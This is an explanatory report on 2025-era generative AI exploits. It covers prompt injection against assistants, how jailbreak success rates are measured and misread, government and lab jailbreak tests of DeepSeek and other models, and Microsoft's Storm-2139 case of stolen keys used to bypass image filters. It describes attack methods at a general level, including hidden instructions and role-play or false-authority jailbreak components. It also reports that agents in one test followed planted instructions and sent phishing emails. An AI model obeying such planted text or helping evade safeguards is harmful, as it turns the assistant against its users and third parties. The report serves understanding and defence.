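# Generative AI exploits in 2025: jailbreaks, cloned-voice fraud and prompt injection against AI assistants

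## What counts as an exploit, and what counts as evidence of one

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images or speech on request. Most have safeguards (training, filters and account checks) meant to stop them from giving harmful help. An exploit uses such a system against its builders' intentions, or against people who rely on it or receive its output. The 2025 cases fall into three groups. In jailbreaking, users worded prompts to get past AI models' safeguards. In prompt injection, attackers hid instructions in emails, web pages and code for someone else's AI assistant to read and follow. In cloned-voice fraud, impostors used synthetic speech to impersonate people, including Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state.

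### How an assistant is built

An assistant is built around a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). By itself, the model only continues the text it receives. To turn it into a product, a developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that define the assistant's job and its limits. The user then types a request. Other software fetches documents that may be relevant, such as old emails or web pages, and tools let the model take actions as well as write text. A model that can act through tools is called an agent. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists the parts of an assistant for programmers: the model, an environment that runs its tools, a registry of add-on skills, and access to files, the command line and the web.

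The system prompt, the user's words, documents and tool results all reach the model as one run of text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes the simplest case, in which the application adds the user's words to the system prompt and feeds both to the model as a single command. Developers label each piece as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank them. The system prompt takes priority over the user's words, and the model should treat text from a tool as information rather than instructions.

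Suppose a member of a gardening club asks her assistant to summarise the minutes of the last meeting. Near the end, the club secretary has added, as a joke, that anyone summarising them must mention her prize-winning marrow. A human reader would recognise the joke. The model receives the developer's instructions, the member's request and the minutes one after another, and the line about the marrow is an instruction in plain English, just as the request is. The summary may leave the line out, report it as something the secretary wrote, or mention the marrow as instructed. Nothing in the design guarantees which. The line would be an attack if it demanded a private file instead and the assistant had a tool for sending mail.

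Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem that programmers have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by telling the database which part of a query is data, so that it never runs that part. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no equivalent setting because they process instructions and data in the same way, by predicting the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises developers to limit what an assistant can do if an attack succeeds.

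Commenting on EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that models are "incapable of considering the source of the tokens". That is slightly too strong, because labelling a passage's source does leave a trace in a model's internal activity. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found this trace with a probe, a simple classifier that reads that activity. They trained it on identical passages with different labels, so it could learn only the trace left by the label. But writing style left the same trace, and a stronger one. When they labelled an entire conversation about gardening as the user's words, the probe still gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability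 of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being the user's words.

Ye and colleagues also found that this confusion went along with real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. In another of their tests, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model. The researchers suspect that models resist these injections because they resemble attacks seen in training, in which case new wording could get through. So models have a boundary of sorts that often holds, but developers cannot rely on it.

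### Who attacks, who is deceived, who is harmed

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to bypass the AI's safeguards, which doesn't require deceiving a person. Any harm usually falls on third parties, such as the organisations targeted in the espionage campaign that misused Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Many jailbreaks harm nobody because the user is a researcher or merely curious.

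In prompt injection, the user is the victim. An outsider, who may have no account with the service, plants text where the assistant will read it. This misleads the model into acting for the outsider with the user's permissions. The user may have done nothing more than ask for a summary.

Voice fraud does not require the model to fail. A voice-cloning tool uses recordings of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them, and it is working as designed when the likeness is convincing. The fraud deceives the listener, who may lose money or give away information, and it also harms the person whose voice was cloned. Making models better at separating instructions from data would not help either of them.

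Writers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained of people who say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. By his definition, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Ye and colleagues define the term differently and count a chat user who imitates the system prompt as a prompt injector. If attacks are classified by who carries them out, that user is a jailbreaker. The choice of definition affects any count of cases, because companies handle the two kinds of report very differently.

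### Success rates

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 100 jailbreak attempts produce 30 forbidden answers, the rate is 30%. Testers disagree about what counts as an attempt or a success.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined well-known jailbreak studies and found that the published success rate is often the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in many tries. In one comparison, a method scored 89% with 392 answers to choose from for each request, while its rival scored 31% with only one. A request that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Meta's older model Llama 2 7B. With the randomness of the answers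 turned up and 50 tries per request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

The judge that marks each answer as harmful or not, usually another AI model, also makes errors. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, the measured rate will average tα + f(1 − α). Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge marks 80% of each model's answers correctly. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.3 for the first model, its measured rate will average 60%. If t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the second, its measured rate will average 46%. A league table would then show a 14-point gap between two equally weak models.

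A success rate means little without the number of tries, the list of requests and the method used to judge the responses. The list matters because it may include requests that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found a set of supposedly harmful prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

### CVE numbers and severity scores

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of software flaws. The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains it with backing from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The catalogue gives each flaw a unique number and a description, as NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* explains. A CVE number lets people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not mean that anyone has used it.

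Many entries also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". The score reflects factors such as how hard the attack is, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much data could leak. It does not measure how likely an attack is. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

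Even the severity of a flaw is partly a matter of judgement. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and the NVD scored it 7.5, according to the record reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both judged that the attack was easy and could expose a great deal of data. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, but the NVD made neither judgement. The same record includes a CISA assessment from 14 June 2025 that lists no exploitation, so a vendor can rate a flaw in its own product as critical even when there is no known victim.

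Second opinions of this kind will become rarer. NIST (2026), the standards institute that runs the NVD, announced in April 2026 that it would no longer routinely score flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

CVE counts are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail, because a company with fewer entries may have a narrower policy for assigning them. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, which users cannot patch. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, even though the affected product, Copilot, is also a hosted service.

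### Three grades of evidence

A laboratory evaluation tests a model or a defence under conditions the testers set. A live demonstration is an attack researchers carry out on a deployed product without a real victim. A field attack has a real target and an attacker who wants gain or harm. Security catalogues use much the same scale. ATLAS, MITRE's collection of attack techniques against AI systems, added a "maturity" field in 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in an actual incident. The newest version of CVSS likewise separates flaws with no known exploit from those with a proof of concept and those under attack, according to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*.

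Only laboratory tests give a proper rate, because only there is the number of attempts known. They can also compare two models under equal conditions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, from the research arm of a security company, Kaur (2026) calculates how much the value of a clean result depends on the rarity of the failure. If a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a run of 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A modest test is therefore good evidence about common failures but close to none about rare and catastrophic ones. Kaur also notes that an attack that succeeds against 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones cannot tell them apart.

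A live demonstration gives more certain evidence on a narrower question, which is whether an attack could work against the product as sold, with its filters and permissions in place. One reproducible success is enough to show that it could. A demonstration cannot show how often the attack would have worked across many customers, or whether any criminal would have bothered to use it. Researchers also tend to publish the attempts that worked.

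A field attack shows that somebody was willing to try, which no number of successful laboratory attacks can show. Establishing more requires evidence of the outcome, because the attempt may have failed, and of the AI's role, because the attacker might have succeeded without it. Field cases are the best evidence that a threat is real but the worst evidence of how often it occurs, because the number of attempts is nearly always unknown.

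### Who does the reporting

Much of what the public knows about misuse comes from the companies whose products were misused, which hold the logs and decide what to publish. Even a careful report can omit key figures. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a sound method, in which Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail and Docs with a defence switched on and then off. The post reports that attacks now succeed less often but doesn't say by how much.

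Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI system may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% had policies that mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that covered AI flaws, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. Reports made through official channels will therefore understate how common jailbreaks are. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Most of those incidents concerned harmful content, whereas vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical flaws.

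Security firms have the opposite incentive, since they sell the remedy. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, put the share of AI-driven ransomware attacks at 80%. Two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that the government advisories the paper cited as evidence did not mention AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after experts ridiculed it. Gooding was also writing for a security vendor, so a commercial interest does not make a claim false, but it is a reason to look for the method before repeating the number.

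Victims probably underreport exploits. Someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending money may be ashamed, and a firm may fear for its reputation. Other victims never find out. Some prompt injections are zero-click, meaning that they work without the victim opening or approving anything, so an assistant can pass on a file without its user knowing. An official entry of "no exploitation" therefore means only that nobody had noticed any.

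## Jailbreak tests of newly released models: DeepSeek-R1 and its rivals

In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, reportedly for a small fraction of the usual training cost. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware could run a copy. Security researchers published a jailbreak test of R1 before the end of the month. That test and later ones were laboratory evaluations.

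### Fifty requests out of 400

The best-known test came from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then looked for a way to get each request past R1's safeguards, and it succeeded with all 50. The test cost less than $50.

The 50 items in Cisco's test were harmful requests, not common "jailbreak" prompts as Fortune (2025) described them. The program supplied the jailbreaks, so Cisco's success rate is the share of requests for which the program found one, however many tries it took. Cisco's post doesn't give the number of tries.

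The program's 50 successes on 50 requests support a success rate against R1 of at least about 94% on HarmBench's 400 requests, but not necessarily 100%. If the program can beat R1 on a share p of the 400, the chance that 50 random requests all fall within that share is p⁵⁰. If p were 0.9, a perfect score would turn up only about once in 200 such tests. Setting p⁵⁰ equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound, p ≈ 0.942. Any smaller share would produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty.

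That is a strong result for such a small sample, but it covers only requests like HarmBench's, this particular attack and the settings Cisco chose. Cisco ran every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers and makes a test easier to repeat. Ordinary users usually get some randomness, and Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2 that more randomness can give a model more chances to fail.

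Cisco ran the same test on five other models, according to ITPro: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SecurityWeek reported that the attack succeeded on 26% of requests to o1-preview and on between 36% and 96% for the others. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported the 36% rate for Claude, and Futurism reported the 96% rate for Llama.

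With 50 requests, 96% means 48 successes, so Llama and R1 differed by only two requests, too few to rank them. The 13 successes against o1-preview are compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 40%, a range that includes Claude's score. The gap between o1-preview and R1 is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain much of the order between them.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) and distillation (training on another model's outputs), "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Its own results give this little support. The only other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, resisted jailbreaks best, while Llama, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Cisco would have had to compare versions of one model trained with and without these methods to show that they were to blame.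 A reader commenting under the post offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety. Cisco also has a commercial interest, since the post recommends that businesses buy third-party guardrails and names Cisco's own.

### The US government's comparison

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards institute NIST, published a broader comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, a revised R1 and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

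This 94% matches the lower bound from Cisco's sample only by coincidence, since CAISI measured it directly, on a later model and with a different attack. In both tests, though, DeepSeek's models rarely resisted a jailbreak. CAISI also tested prompt injection in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow planted instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware.

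The evidence for a contrast between Chinese and American models is weaker. Llama 3.1 is American, and Cisco's program jailbroke it on 48 of 50 requests, but CAISI's comparison included no Llama model. CAISI was also evaluating Chinese models under instructions in a presidential plan, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates". These are reasons to look at which American models CAISI chose, though they don't make the 94% figure wrong.

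The models may not have run under equal conditions either. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* states that CAISI ran them from their weights on local machines. But GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights, so CAISI probably reached those two through their makers' servers, which may have applied extra filters. The test would then have compared DeepSeek models without such filters to American models with them. Filters are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. The weights of gpt-oss are public, and TechRepublic puts the American models' failure rates at between 5% and 12%. If gpt-oss was part of the jailbreak comparison, its failure rate was low even without extra filters.

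DeepSeek's later models have not done better. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026 with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It reported in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

Other Chinese developers may be doing more to prevent jailbreaks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, and found it "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The same assessment found that, even without a jailbreak, GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

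### Hours of expert work

A success rate depends heavily on the attack, and a strong enough attack may beat every model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has therefore instead measured how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards.

The institute's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Xander Davies leads this work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies (2025) contrasted them with one-off lapses in which a model says something toxic. Someone trying to misuse a model for a complicated project would need many answers, and a universal jailbreak is a repeatable way to get them.

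AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. AISI tried to make both answer requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert broke through the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested, including these two.

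Seven hours is unusually long for a 2025 model. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. Davies described one model that took about five hours for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This helps explain why a company can publish impressive test results for a new model while users post embarrassing answers from it the same day. The company may have defended one narrow subject very well and left the rest much as it was.

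The improvement seems to come from deliberate work by the companies. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models were slightly more resistant, but that trend is far too small to explain a fortyfold change. AISI credits better safety training, faster repair of known jailbreaks and extra layers of monitoring.

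One such layer is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that watch a conversation and try to catch harmful exchanges. Anthropic invited the public to attack them in February 2025. Davies's team also tested them, reported the attacks it found and worked with Anthropic to fix the flaws. Each classifier needs computing power, and a strict one also blocks harmless questions. AISI suggests that subjects with few innocent uses are therefore easier to defend. A strict filter on the details of biological weapons inconveniences few people, but much of what a criminal hacker wants to know is also everyday work for a security engineer.

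Models with public weights gain little from these layers, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the monitoring. Cheap techniques can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and the developer cannot fix copies that other people hold. AISI broke open-weight models very quickly. A low score for R1 therefore reflects both DeepSeek's training and its decision to publish the weights.

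Davies himself called expert time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who the experts are and what they already know, and the 10 minutes for the earlier system reflect a jailbreak that somebody else had found. It also measures only how long a jailbreak takes to find. Seven hours of skilled work may produce a text that a novice can copy in seconds, until the company notices and blocks it. The fortyfold figure comes from one pair of systems, which AISI doesn't name.

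Automation may make expert hours obsolete as a measure of how much work a jailbreak takes. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Software does the searching that an expert would otherwise do by hand.

### The price of a jailbreak in 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest comparable measure, an estimate of how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The researchers tested the models for FAR.AI in July 2026, using attacks built from 67 components. These cover role play and fiction, documents for the model to complete, false claims of authority, encoding or translation, and invented earlier conversation. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of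 which the researchers tried 1,000 at random and another 500 that experts had put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
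|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. For Grok, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the experts' combinations. Timm and colleagues found that the experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses more successfully and did not find new kinds.

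Like Cisco's 50 out of 50, the zeros come from a small sample and leave the true rate uncertain. If a share q of all random combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of up to three in 1,000, or about 300,000 jailbreaks among 100 million combinations, so the last two prices in the table are minimums.

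The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, naming Boundary Point Jailbreaking as an example. So their zeros don't conflict with AISI's record of breaking every system it had tested. In its own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warns that the dollar figures show how hard it is to find a jailbreak with its tools, not what anyone would pay for one. The figures also can't be converted into AISI's hours, because AISI was measuring skilled people who change their approach as they go.

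By both measures, safeguards vary widely between models on sale at the same time, roughly tenfold in Davies's hours and more than a hundredfold in FAR.AI's dollars. FAR.AI concludes that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Good safeguards on the most capable models may still be worthwhile, because cheaper and less protected models take time to catch up. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and other defenders can prepare.

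GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much jailbreak tests depend on which safeguards are active. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model. But when OpenAI announced the newer GPT-6 Astra, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these tests target the model without the classifiers that protect it in production, and that their fixed set of prompts came from programs instructed to beat earlier models. A failure rate of 41% would also fall short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold, so the two results are compatible.

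### Whether the answers are any use

All these figures count answers that a model should not have given, but such answers may still be wrong, vague or no better than a web search. Cisco's test was especially open to this objection because it counted an "affirmative answer" from R1 as a success. Software detected refusals and people verified the jailbreaks, but Cisco describes no check that a recipe would work. AISI similarly warns that a model's compliance in its own tests does not show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

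AISI reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks draw out is almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. These jailbreaks therefore do little to reduce the accuracy of the answers, but it remains open whether even an unprotected model would help anyone.

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% success in the AI group. Some of the plans AISI had rated feasible also worked in a real laboratory.

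Together, these findings make it likely that a jailbroken model could give a novice real help with the planning, but they don't show that the novice could carry out the plan. AISI says novices with access to a model have completed difficult laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but building a weapon takes much more than completing a single task. The extortion and espionage campaigns that used Claude Code are more direct evidence that misuse can be practical, though in cybercrime rather than biology.

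Some testers have responded by setting a stricter standard for what counts as a successful jailbreak. In one set of tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scored answers by whether they could meaningfully help someone do harm, so a harmless reply to a harmful request did not count against the model. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president whom Futurism quoted, defended the simpler kind of test because jailbreaks can create legal and commercial risks for businesses that build models into important systems. That is a fair argument for testing R1 before buying it, but it has little to do with whether R1 makes dangerous knowledge easier to get.

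In June 2026 the disagreement affected a product in use. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so it suspended access for everyone.

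Anthropic disputed the finding's significance. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it called the jailbreak narrow and "non-universal", and described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, agreed. She had read the government's report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid to do so. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Fable had refused one wording of a request about insecure code and accepted another. She considered this the model "working as intended" for defenders.

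Anthropic had an obvious interest in that reading, but its point about other models is sound. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the jailbreak added little danger, even if it broke Anthropic's rules. Fable refused one wording and accepted another, which is more awkward for the company because it suggests that the refusal wasn't protecting much. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, the jailbreak no longer worked, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

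## Storm-2139: stolen accounts used to get past image safeguards

In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused ten unidentified people of breaking into its customers' accounts to make thousands of forbidden images. It later said that many were sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Most of the misuse it describes took place between July and September 2024. This was a field attack that harmed the people in the images and the customers whose accounts were charged for them.

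Nearly everything known about the case comes from Microsoft, which filed the lawsuit and holds the logs. The only known court orders are preliminary, so Microsoft's account of who did what remains an allegation.

### From a stolen key to a finished image

The group allegedly used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that rents OpenAI's models to businesses. One of those models, DALL·E, makes images from written descriptions. A customer's software can identify itself by sending an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers, with each request. The key is practically impossible to guess, but anyone who has a copy can use it.

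Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited content, according to its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Some of the keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group collected credentials customers had left exposed on public websites. This can happen when a programmer writes a key into code and then publishes the code. Microsoft is less certain in the complaint, where it describes "systematic API Key theft" but concedes that it doesn't know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys. It adds that at least one defendant had a history on a website that trades in data from breaches.

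Members of the group then built software to use the keys. One program, de3u, let users request images through a simple screen, without writing code. The other, a reverse proxy, relayed their requests to Microsoft and returned the results. Because the requests carried a stolen key, they looked as if they came from a paying customer. Microsoft alleges that the software also helped users get around the content filters and could remove the hidden label that marks an image as AI-made.

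Microsoft says that members of the group then resold access, with detailed instructions for making forbidden images. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes a tip to Microsoft's lawyers about a server on the chat service Discord that offered Azure access for over $100.

The buyers made the images. In January, CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* noted that neither the complaint nor Microsoft's blog post described what the images showed. In February, Microsoft disclosed that they included sexual images of celebrities, but it kept the images, the prompts and the celebrities' names out of its filings. This protects the victims from further exposure, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many of the "thousands" of harmful images were sexual or showed a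 real person.

### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a post of 27 February 2025, divides Storm-2139 into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users, who made the images. On the same day Microsoft filed its proposed amended complaint, which named four defendants, all of whom use aliases online. Microsoft believes that "Fiz" lives in Iran, "Drago" in the United Kingdom, "cg-dot" in Hong Kong and "Asakuri" in Vietnam. An alleged supplier in Austria and seven alleged users remained unnamed.

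The roles are less distinct than the three labels suggest. Microsoft's post calls the four the "primary developers" of the tools, but its diagram shows only cg-dot as a creator and the other three as providers. The complaint attributes the selling to five suppliers joined by "and/or", so it is unclear which of them sold anything. An anonymous emailer told Microsoft's lawyers that the people Microsoft had first sued "don't even sell anything" and blamed a different group. This is weak evidence, because the emailer may have been a rival or a suspect.

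Three of the seven users don't appear to have made any prohibited images. Microsoft accuses them only of accessing its systems without permission. They may have wanted a good model without paying full price, and safeguards against harmful content wouldn't prevent that kind of use.

By late February Microsoft had placed one member of the group in Illinois and another in Florida, though Masada had called the group "foreign-based" in January. Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals and withheld both names to avoid disrupting possible investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Outs Hackers Behind Tools to Bypass Generative AI Guardrails* (2025). The Illinois suspect allegedly wrote the relay software, one of the scheme's two main tools, as Lyons reported for The Register. Because of the possible criminal case, Microsoft dropped its civil claims against this person but kept the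 right to bring them again.

### The seizure and the search for names

Microsoft sued on 19 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, before it knew who the defendants were. Suing there gave Microsoft some power over people living abroad, because the group used a web address ending in .net and the company that manages all .net addresses is based in Reston, Virginia. The relay also copied finished images to a rented Amazon computer in the state.

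The lawsuit stayed sealed until January, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme*, so the defendants had no public warning. Grande (2025) reports in *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* that a judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website the company considered essential to the scheme. Microsoft could then redirect the site's traffic to its own servers and study it. The company told CyberScoop that it had also secured faster access to evidence and the preservation of records where the group's infrastructure was hosted.

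After the seizure, some of the defendants allegedly tried to hide evidence by deleting web pages, the code for de3u and parts of the relay, according to Kowatek's *Microsoft Sues Hacking Group Exploiting Azure AI for Harmful Content Creation*. When the filings became public on 10 January 2025, people on forums that Microsoft was monitoring began to guess who the defendants were. The next day an anonymous user of the message board 4chan discussed Fiz's real name in a post that Lyons found cited in Microsoft's filings. Other users published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and some suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another.

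Microsoft first sued ten unknown defendants, and within ten weeks it had named four. Some of the evidence it has published is gossip from people with reasons to shift the blame, though the seized traffic and the hosts' records may be stronger.

Cancelling and replacing the stolen keys probably did more to stop the image-making than the seizure did. Microsoft says the misuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024, about three months before it went to court. Yet Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a page about its legal actions, credits the court case with cutting off the group's revenue. An email that Microsoft's lawyers received on 11 January, after the seizure, said that Drago "is using and selling Azure". If that was true, at least one seller was still active after the keys were cancelled and the website was seized. The amended complaint also alleges that the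 scheme's communications continued until "at least January 2025", followed by an unfilled placeholder for the date.

### What a test of refusals would miss

OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from DALL·E's training data, and Microsoft's filters checked both the request and the result. These safeguards blocked some requests, but users revised those requests and shared what worked, according to investigators quoted in a later Microsoft feature. Microsoft says it has since closed the gaps they used. A good jailbreak test like Cisco's might have found those gaps earlier by sending DALL·E a list of forbidden requests and counting how many produced an image.

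The rest of the scheme depended on weaknesses outside the model. Microsoft restricted Azure OpenAI to customers who met its criteria and required them to give their real names and locations. But those checks applied to the company that opened the account, so anyone who later obtained its key could use the service without passing them. Microsoft blames exposed keys, and it advised customers to replace keys with logins tied to a person or role for important systems. Keys were still the default for most Azure services, though, so the weakness wasn't only the customers' fault.

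Microsoft also used software to monitor accounts for harmful content and suspicious patterns, and its staff could review what the software flagged. If they confirmed abuse, Microsoft would email the customer to ask for an explanation, and could suspend the account if the abuse continued. When the key was stolen, that email would go to the victim rather than the abuser. It may still alert the victim to the theft, but the thief loses only that key and may have others. Anthropic's bans on accounts that misused Claude Code would have the same weakness against someone using stolen accounts.

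FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak, but an attacker with a stolen account can charge that cost to its owner. Microsoft alleges that the defendants knew they were using up balances that customers had paid for. Resale also lets many unskilled buyers use a tool that one skilled person built. A success rate measured on a single account doesn't reflect either effect.

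If DALL·E had never produced a sexual image of a real person, nobody could have used the stolen keys to make one, but the thieves could still have spent the customers' money and resold access for other purposes. Perfect protection of the keys would not have stopped users from opening their own accounts and trying to jailbreak DALL·E. However, they would have had to pass Microsoft's checks and pay for each attempt, and any suspension would have applied to their own accounts.

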